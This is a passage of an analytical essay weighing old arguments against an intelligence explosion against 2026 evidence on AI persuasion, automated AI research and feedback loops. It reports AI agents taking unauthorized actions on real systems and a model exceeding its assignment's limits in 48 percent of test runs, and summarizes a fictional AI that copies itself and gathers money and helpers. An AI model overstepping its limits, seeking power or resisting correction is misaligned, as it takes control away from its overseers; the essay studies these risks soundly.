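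Both critics cited the training method as a reason for doubt, but Cegłowski underestimated how far retraining on more data would go. The basic method behind the speech and photo recognition of 2016 later produced systems that prove theorems. He was also wrong that nothing else would help. OpenAI tripled Sol's score without retraining it, and Astra scored 24 points higher in the Standard harness at maximum effort than at medium effort.

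Walsh had argued that a network that gets better at recognizing speech doesn't become a better learning algorithm. That was true of speech recognizers, but a language model can learn a new game from the moves it has just made, without any change to its weights. Nobody gave GPT-6 Astra a program for learning unfamiliar games the way DeepMind's programmers gave one to AlphaGo Zero. So training on enough tasks can make a network better at learning as well as better at the tasks. It does not follow that a model will keep getting better at learning without its engineers, which was the kind of improvement Walsh thought proponents took for granted.

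Some researchers still think the current approach to AI lacks something. Case and Danger believe that explicit, human-readable reasoning would make AI cheaper and easier to check. When they combined their program with the best neural entry from the previous year's competition, the combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, so the two methods do complement each other. ARC Prize's description of Astra suggests that explicit reasoning can also come from a neural network, which in that case wrote the rules for itself.

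### Can a machine talk people round?

Cegłowski used the example of Hawking and his cat to question whether a very intelligent machine would be good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested existing systems against some of the best human persuaders they could find. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

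In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the participants' change in opinion with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | How many | Preparation | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
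|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research in all, plus coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

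The debaters had chosen the topics, and the best performer in their group stood to win £1,000. Their coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still won, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

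Cegłowski used the example of Hawking and his cat to picture a mind that would find us as foreign as we find cats. Current AI systems are different, partly because they learned from human writing and so start with a great deal of information about how people think.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on the length and speed of its messages, so the results don't show that it understood people better than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, its lead vanished. The number of checkable factual claims in its conversations also fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number predicted persuasiveness very well. Accuracy mattered surprisingly little, since the number of accurate claims predicted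 persuasiveness less well than the total did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

This fits the argument that machines might gain power from speed more than from genius. A canvasser in the study had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their career, which at 14 minutes each is more than 2,300 hours of talking. If 10,000 people were willing to talk, a company running 10,000 copies of a model could hold as many conversations in about 15 minutes.

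Finding them would be hard, since these participants were paid. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

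A shift of 13 points on a policy question, or a gift of a few pence, is also far less than the "hyperpersuasion" that Cegłowski mocked. The experiments didn't ask anyone to give up something they badly wanted to keep, whereas Hawking's cat wants to stay out of the carrier. They show that a machine can be better than human experts at ordinary persuasion. That is enough to matter in elections and fraud, but it may not be enough to take power from people who are trying to hold on to it.

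Cegłowski's 2016 warning about a more worldly danger, that technology companies had built a powerful system of social control, has held up better. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that supply it could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Emus, poems and idle roommates

The persuasion experiments have no bearing on Cegłowski's emu example, because written arguments don't work on emus and the birds had plenty of room to escape. ARC-AGI-3 is slightly more relevant because it tests whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar situation in a few attempts, but nothing in its puzzles runs away or hides. Whether intelligence wins against opponents who scatter across open country is about as unsettled as it was in 2016.

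There is more evidence about motives. Cegłowski had expected even a paperclip maximizer to end up writing poems. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments argued for whichever proposal the researchers assigned them, and raised money for a charity someone else had picked. They were complex enough to beat world champions and still followed their instructions. This supports the claim that a highly capable system can pursue almost any goal, at least when a user's instructions set that goal. It is weaker evidence about a system with lasting goals of its own.

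AI systems have not turned out like the idle roommate either, and when one behaved somewhat like him, its maker treated the behavior as a fault to correct. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra complained that it stopped in the middle of long jobs to ask strange questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models weren't perfect and said it meant to improve how they behave in use, which fits MIRI's argument from profit.

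The more serious trouble in 2026 came when AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, took unauthorized actions on real computer systems. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds the limits of its assignment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without the safeguards used in the public product.

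This is a limited version of what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. A system trying to finish a task, whatever the task is, has a reason to ignore a boundary that stands in its way. But a system can overstep its assignment without seeking power. To show that a machine seeks power in Bostrom's sense, researchers would have to find it gathering resources or resisting correction across many different tasks, including ones where doing so didn't help with the task.

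GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its limits in OpenAI's trials. If that result holds outside the test, it supports the view that people can correct machines by trial and error, because a fault in one model led to a fix in the next. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own product and knew what kind of failure it was looking for. Live Science reported that within weeks of Astra's launch, OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

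## Is AI speeding up its own development?

Walsh argued in 2016 that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. He pointed out that the improvements in deep learning algorithms had come from people, not from the algorithms themselves.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models suggest changes to a computer program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions go into the next round. One program it improved was a routine used to train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The routine became 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve therefore helped to build its own successor, but only a little. The routine took up about 5 percent of the training time, so even an instant version could not have saved more than that.

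In a similar exercise, Anthropic has its Claude models speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. The task suits a machine, which can time every version and try again as many times as needed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) explains why such gains may come in spurts. Some programs have limited room to improve, such as a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity and so can at most double its speed. And if training consists of two processes and AI speeds up only one, the other soon takes nearly all the time. A 52-fold gain on one exercise therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times faster.

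The answer also depends on what people mean by self-improvement. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found researchers using the term both for a model that revises its own draft answer, which leaves the model unchanged, and for one that trains on data it generated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without human help, and the company wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet".

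### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, Claude leads work when it completes the task and people supervise only the general direction. By Anthropic's count, the share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

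Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is doubly a self-report. It shows who did the work but doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude leads 26 percent of the research and people lead the other 74 percent, the total is only about 1.35 times what people lead. The true gain might be smaller if people kept the most valuable work, or larger because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

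Other measures try to capture the speed-up more directly. Several come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time open-source developers took over tasks, in a METR trial | Early 2025 | 19 percent longer with AI |
| The same for those of the developers who joined a later trial | Late 2025 | 18 percent shorter with AI, but possibly anywhere from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer |
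| Technical workers' own estimates of the value of their work | March 2026 | 2 times as much with AI |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates, using Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 times as productive |
| Code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the level of 2021 to 2024 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates, using its best internal model | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times as productive |

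The results differ so much partly because the studies measured different things. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical technical worker estimated that AI made them work 3 times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap may arise because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, even when the extra work adds little value.

METR's first trial also showed that developers' estimates of their own speed could be quite unreliable. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and because of how Anthropic had framed it.

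Trials avoid this problem, but METR (2026) warned that the later trial may have missed the developers and tasks AI helps most, in which case it understates the gain. The two results still point in the same direction as the surveys. AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025 and probably sped them up by the end of that year.

A count of merged code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the eightfold increase implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His condition is hard to meet, since language models can easily produce wordy code.

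Walsh's argument was about learning to learn, and the best evidence on that concerns how well AI chooses what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 percent. That lead is modest, and Anthropic was again testing its own product, but no program in 2016 could have taken part in such a comparison.

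### Has the pace doubled?

Good's argument requires better machines to arrive sooner because machines helped to design them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the outside group METR published in November 2026, is the first detailed check of whether this is happening inside a leading AI company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, staffing data and figures for computing power, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

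METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speedup. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

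If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, it has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate by itself.

The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear answers, so they may overstate progress on messier work. The acceleration also appears mainly in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

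A jump of that kind need not come from AI doing research. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that three of the four measures had accelerated and attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR had reasons to think that no such one-off advance explained the latest figures, but readers can't check most of them because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

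Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by exactly how much. That is a fair reason for secrecy if the speed-up is real, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment.

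Anthropic's safety policy requires extra precautions once AI progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In its August risk report, the company did not believe it had reached this threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and in September it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

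By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Whether she is right depends on whether the policy counts the total speed-up or only AI's share of it. The total, 1.9, is close enough to 2 to count, given the uncertainty, but AI's share, about 1.7, falls somewhat short.

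A doubled pace of AI development would not by itself be a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. METR found that Anthropic's computing power was still growing, though no faster than before, and nobody has seen what would happen to the pace of development if that growth stopped.

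### Where the work piles up

Chollet expected the parts of a system that don't improve to hold back the part that does, and some evidence from 2026 seems to fit this prediction. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The same thing seems to happen across the software industry. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. The rest of the work on a release, such as deciding what to build and testing it, had not sped up nearly as much.

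Open-ended research is even harder to hand over to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to support a general conclusion, but they suggest that in mid-2026 an agent could run the experiments for a paper without being able to tell what would make the paper good.

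Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives a general reason to expect friction, which is that more work is wasted or repeated as a company adds computing power and agents to a problem. The author expects progress to look in hindsight more like a straight line than an exponential, and cites the same "complexity brake" that Walsh took from Allen and Greaves.

These bottlenecks are real, but people can work on them. A company whose engineers can't read code fast enough has a strong reason to train an AI to review it. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is notable because it had inside access. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

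Computing power is the most disputed possible bottleneck. AI researchers need it for experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments and other work, and 10 percent for the final training of its products. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as many chips as before. Whether that would matter depends on how far clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky thought the sped-up researchers he imagined would. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in wages and computing costs, but their results were inconclusive.

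There is a second way for computing power to hold AI back. Some improvements in algorithms help only very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000, but doubling A again achieves nothing until the company has more chips. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had indeed improved mostly for large models. But this may be because researchers always expected to have more computing power next year and looked for methods that would use it. Researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different methods and find them.

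Some of the limits are social rather than technical. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Chollet had this kind of opposing force in mind, and no improvement in an AI's design would remove it.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

In the growth model used to compare Chollet with Yudkowsky, the outcome depends on r, the number of times AI's capability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Each doubling comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1. Nobody had estimated r in 2017, but several estimates now exist.

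Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three links:

1. **From research to better algorithms.** The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls to about a third each year, while research effort roughly triples. Algorithms therefore double in efficiency about once for each doubling of research.
2. **From better algorithms to capability.** A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index.
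3. **From capability back to research.** This is the link that nobody has measured well. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

The researchers estimated the third link by comparing two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI clearly helped programmers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said AI made them 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. The researchers thought the fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate, so the true figure per point may be lower. They concluded that the feedback was not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

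In the growth model, these figures imply an r of about 0.56. Doubling research adds 4.5 points, which at 9 percent each make research about 48 percent more productive. For r to equal 1, its productivity would have to double. Chollet's straight line corresponds to an r of 0.5, so on this estimate he was nearly right about a self-improving AI with a fixed supply of chips.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), considered a company in which AI already does all the research. Their middle estimate of r was about 1.2, with a wide range extending well below 1. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the company would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

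The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took 12 months and AI had no additional computing power.

| Returns to research, r | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 12, 21, 35, 60 | About 300 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | About 53 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 11, 10, 8 | About 6 years |

The estimates are uncertain enough to include both the first row and the last. The first doubling might also take much less than a year, which could badly surprise even someone who is right that there will be no runaway. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a calculation in which r is only 0.7, so the process slows down from the start. Full automation still produces 3.5 years' worth of progress in its first year, because so many AI researchers start work at once.

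METR (2026) published a note by two of the economists, who called their calibration "very loose". They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

The newest figures make the third link look stronger. According to METR, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model gave them twice the productivity gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they were right, and the internal model was less than 4.5 points better on the Epoch index, the gain per point would exceed the threshold. But the new figure comes from informal Slack polls, and anyone who doubts that staff were 4 times as productive in the spring has even more reason to doubt the autumn figure of 12 times.

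The writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas a rise from 9 percent to 15 percent is less than a doubling. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his argument that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and that progress had shown no sign of accelerating. METR's report, published two months later, casts doubt on the last point, at least for Anthropic, but the other two still hold. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of progress in AI had cost more than the one before, and concluded that ideas were probably getting harder to find.

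On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went in about three years from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. Researchers can check results in both fields and give a machine thousands of rounds of practice. He also estimated that an automated researcher working around the clock at 10 times human speed would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

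The resemblance is only partial, because a computer can check a proof much faster than a company can train a large model to see whether an idea works. Patel's argument is strongest for the questions in AI research that small, quick experiments can settle, but nobody has shown how much of the research those questions make up.

All of these estimates leave out the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added two more loops. Progress in one field of research helps the others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In this kind of model the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 could together produce explosive growth, although neither could alone. In one simple simulation, AI took over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and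 output became infinite within six years.

Real output can't become infinite, so the simulation shows only that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it. An economic feedback loop is also slower than one in software, because people have to build the chip factories and power stations. It is therefore unlikely to produce Bostrom's takeoff in days, but it is a better answer to Chollet, who had treated the surrounding economy only as a brake.

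### A warning from inside the companies

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a paper called *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* According to InfoCom, they include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, all writing in a personal capacity. Srugim's Israeli news report *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* says that Yoshua Bengio, like Hinton a pioneer of neural networks, also signed it.

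Their argument builds on Good's by adding a larger research workforce. Because a company can copy its AI systems, fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. Years of progress might then take months or less.

The authors called an intelligence explosion uncertain, where Good had written "unquestionably". They named three things that could slow or prevent it: limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of automating research completely, and diminishing returns. Walsh had made the argument about diminishing returns in 2016, and Chollet's bottlenecks cover much of the other two. The critics' main objections had become part of the proponents' own account. Unlike Walsh and Chollet, though, the authors don't think anyone should count on these obstacles.

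Some of the authors work for companies that would profit if investors believed them. In *RSI Is the New AGI*, a roundup of reactions to Anthropic's earlier essay, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick said the essay contained "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". But this paper asked governments to put auditors inside those companies and to limit how fast AI capabilities may grow. People trying to attract investment don't usually ask for such measures.

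The paper also called for governments to make companies report how much of their research they have automated, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues asked for many of the same numbers, because outsiders cannot estimate r properly without them. They found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI systems for research. OpenAI had said only that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, which means the share started below 1 percent.

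## What have the critics and their opponents said since?

Walsh still expects machines to become smarter than people, and Chollet now expects general AI by about 2030. Both still doubt that such machines would take over the world, though their reasons have changed somewhat. Among their opponents, MIRI has largely turned from research to campaigning, and its best-known authors rely less on an intelligence explosion in their arguments than they used to.

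### Walsh on extinction

In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, by 2056 at the latest. His 2018 book *2062* was named after the year by which machines would match people, according to the middle estimate in a survey of AI and robotics experts. The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026) advertised an October talk on his latest book, *God AI*, about what to expect "when machines outsmart us".

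In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Walsh responded with an article, which CNA republished as *How would AI kill all humans?*, ranking five doomsday scenarios from least to most probable. He called superintelligence "still perhaps some distance away", which is vaguer than his 2016 forecast. He admitted that readers might feel less optimistic now that AI had solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics.

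Walsh put Bostrom's paperclip maximizer second from the bottom because it "confuses intelligence with power". Covering the planet with factories would require planning permission, he argued, and interest groups would go to court while activists stood in front of the bulldozers. He thought the spread of data centers was already a little like the paperclip story, and people were pushing back against it.

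In 2016 Walsh had argued mainly that machines might improve slowly. Here he argued that even a superintelligence might not get its way, which is closer to Cegłowski's argument about emus and Chollet's about bottlenecks. But a company needs planning permission only because courts and police can stop it if it builds without any. In Bostrom's story, the machine hides its plans until nobody can stop it. Walsh's argument applies to a machine that acts openly while human institutions still function, so it doesn't address the case that worried Bostrom.

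Walsh took engineered viruses more seriously. Researchers at Stanford had used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, which a mail-order laboratory then made. The experiment cost at most a couple of hundred thousand dollars. According to Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, he was somewhat reassured that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. But smallpox spread easily and killed about three in ten people who caught it, and someone designing a virus could try to avoid the tradeoff.

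Walsh next considered nuclear war. He thought the remaining weapons could kill about half of humanity, mostly through nuclear winter and famine. This is a reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction by starting such a war, but the deaths of half of humanity would still be by far the worst disaster in history.

In the scenario Walsh considered most probable, AI speeds up humanity's self-destruction. Jobs disappear, misinformation spreads, politics becomes more polarized and artificial companions replace human relationships, until society can no longer sustain itself. This resembles Christiano's first account of how a gradual takeoff could end badly. Walsh therefore accepts that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, though he still doubts that a machine will seize the world.

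### Chollet brings his date forward

Chollet wrote in 2017 that general intelligence doesn't exist. Two years later, in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he proposed a way to measure a human-like form of it. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. A program that becomes excellent at one game after millions of rounds is skilled, but on this definition it may not be very intelligent. The two positions are compatible because his measure covers a limited range of tasks, not all possible problems.

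He also defended his 2017 essay's argument in an interview that year, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said it typically doesn't lead to an explosion. His main example was again the linear progress of science. People who think science is accelerating tend to count papers and patents, which he said measure how much work goes in. He preferred a study by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries and the ratings stayed roughly flat over time.

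Nielsen's study, written with Patrick Collison, compared discoveries that had won Nobel Prizes. The number of prizes doesn't grow with the amount of science, so the comparison can't show whether important discoveries have become more frequent.

A flat graph of "significance" despite exponential effort is also compatible with much stronger feedback than Chollet supposed. Suppose the total amount of research in a field doubles every ten years, and each doubling makes the field's tools twice as powerful. Experts who see each doubling as one important advance will report one advance per decade, which is a straight line. But this is the growth model with r equal to 1, in which an AI that did its own research would improve exponentially.

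He was more modest in the interview than in his original title. He called his view an intuition, "not like a mathematical proof of anything", and said he wanted to question a dominant narrative that had become a "belief system" for many people. In describing it as a belief system, he had moved toward Cegłowski's view.

In June 2024 he gave the physicist Sean Carroll two further reasons for doubt. The first was that nothing then in use was on the path to artificial general intelligence. He thought language models stored and recombined patterns but couldn't handle anything really new, and that they had stopped improving because companies had run out of text. He predicted that GPT-5 would be "a big disappointment" and not meaningfully better than GPT-4. He said someone might invent the missing method the following year, but nobody could predict when, so he didn't conclude that general AI was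 far away.

Chollet was right that adding more text would not be enough, but language models did not plateau as he had predicted. Companies found other ways to improve them, including training them to reason at length, and by September 2026 ARC Prize was reporting strong results for one model on the third version of his test.

Carroll also asked Chollet whether an AI could program a smarter AI, and so on. Chollet answered that a language model couldn't invent general AI because it couldn't solve even one of his puzzles, though a four-year-old could. He said a search program that tried millions of designs might work in theory but would waste resources. He argued that people already come up with ideas easily but need a lot of resources to test them, and that years of automated searching for better neural networks had produced no popular design.

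The argument about cost is still a good one, since computing power for experiments remains a possible bottleneck. But Chollet contradicted himself about how scarce ideas were. He said AI was "not idea constrained today" and, less than a minute later, that the field was stuck and "we need new ideas". If the field does need a new idea, a machine good at finding one could make a great difference.

His second reason was that intelligence is only an ability to find a path to a goal and doesn't supply goals of its own. To be dangerous, he argued, a machine would also need its own values, the freedom to act and the power to set goals without supervision, so people would have to engineer the danger "very deliberately". Like Ng in 2015, he thought it pointless to plan for a technology whose form nobody knew.

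Engineers have since given AI agents considerable freedom to act, because customers will pay for a program that finishes a long job by itself. This could happen without anyone wanting a dangerous machine. Chollet may still be right that intelligence and goals are separate, as the orthogonality thesis also implies, but that offers little protection if companies have a commercial reason to combine them.

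Chollet described his test more modestly after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version. In 2019 he had presented it as a measure of human-like general intelligence. In January 2025, in a remark collected on Simon Willison's Weblog, he wrote that people didn't appreciate how simple it was and called it "the simplest, most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible". He could reasonably say that failing the test proves more than passing it does, but that makes a pass weaker evidence than his 2019 description suggested.

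That month he also announced Ndea, a company that is trying to replace the standard method of training neural networks. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview from March 2026, Ndea looks for the shortest program that explains the data, which should need much less data and computing power than a neural network. In the interview, Chollet gave the approach a 10 to 15 percent chance of success. He expected general AI by about 2030 and thought its core might be under 10,000 lines of code, operating on a large store of knowledge. He also favored systems that can keep improving without engineers as a bottleneck.

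This doesn't contradict his 2017 essay, in which he accepted that AI could improve itself and denied only that this would cause an intelligence explosion. But his project could weaken that argument if it succeeds. A machine that learns from little data on cheap hardware would avoid two of the bottlenecks that now slow AI research, and a 10,000-line program would be easy for another machine to read and rewrite.

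### Ng against the extinction warnings

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Ng and Yann LeCun held a public discussion to explain why they thought the pause was a bad idea. Eleven days later, Montgomery (2023), in the post *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, noted that Ng hadn't signed the letter and wrongly suggested that he might be embarrassed about his Mars comparison.

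At the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ng replied in his newsletter with a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He respected several of the signatories but found their arguments vague. He said he couldn't prove that AI wouldn't wipe people out, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't lead aliens to do so.

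Ng reached the same conclusion as in 2015, but for a different reason. He had compared killer robots to overcrowding on Mars because both were far in the future, a reason that weakens as AI improves. His comparison with aliens doesn't depend on how far off the danger is. It is a fair response to anyone who says only that a catastrophe "could happen". But Russell's reply to the Mars comparison applies here too, since nobody is spending enormous sums to attract aliens, as companies are to develop AI.

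That June, Ng discussed the risks with Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in May and begun warning about extinction. They agreed that AI models understand the world to some degree, and that AI scientists should look for a consensus on risk, as climate scientists had done. But in October, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were promoting fears of extinction to bring about regulation that would hurt their competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely.

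Hinton's case shows that money can't explain everyone's fear, but not that the fear is justified. Ng may still be right about what some companies hope to gain from it.

### Brooks, Kelly and Cegłowski

Brooks, who had complained about bad forecasts, published a long list of his own dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and spaceflight on 1 January 2018. He has scored them every New Year since, including in January 2026. He expected a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog by 2048, but did not expect to live to see one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does.

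This is better than the hand-picked examples that he and Yudkowsky used in 2017, because he can't leave out the predictions that fail. It still can't settle the argument about superintelligence, which doesn't depend on how fast companies deploy robots and cars.

Kelly still doubts that intelligence is one thing. In his 2025 essay "The Periodic Table of Cognition", he treats it as a compound of many simpler elements, most of which nobody has identified. This is milder than his first heresy, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Chemists can compare two compounds on any property they like, so the analogy doesn't support that claim.

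People also still share Cegłowski's talk. By early June 2026, users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, had reposted both the Idle Words text and MIRI's reply to it. Neither repost drew much attention, as saved copies show one point and no comments for each.

### Yudkowsky, MIRI and Russell

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training and don't design them in detail, so nobody can choose the systems' goals exactly. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, yet humans invented contraception. They argue that a much more capable machine with slightly wrong goals would kill people as a side effect.

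An intelligence explosion would make this worse, but the argument doesn't require one. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable copies itself onto other computers and acquires money and human helpers before it makes itself much smarter, whereas Cegłowski's robot improves itself over a weekend.

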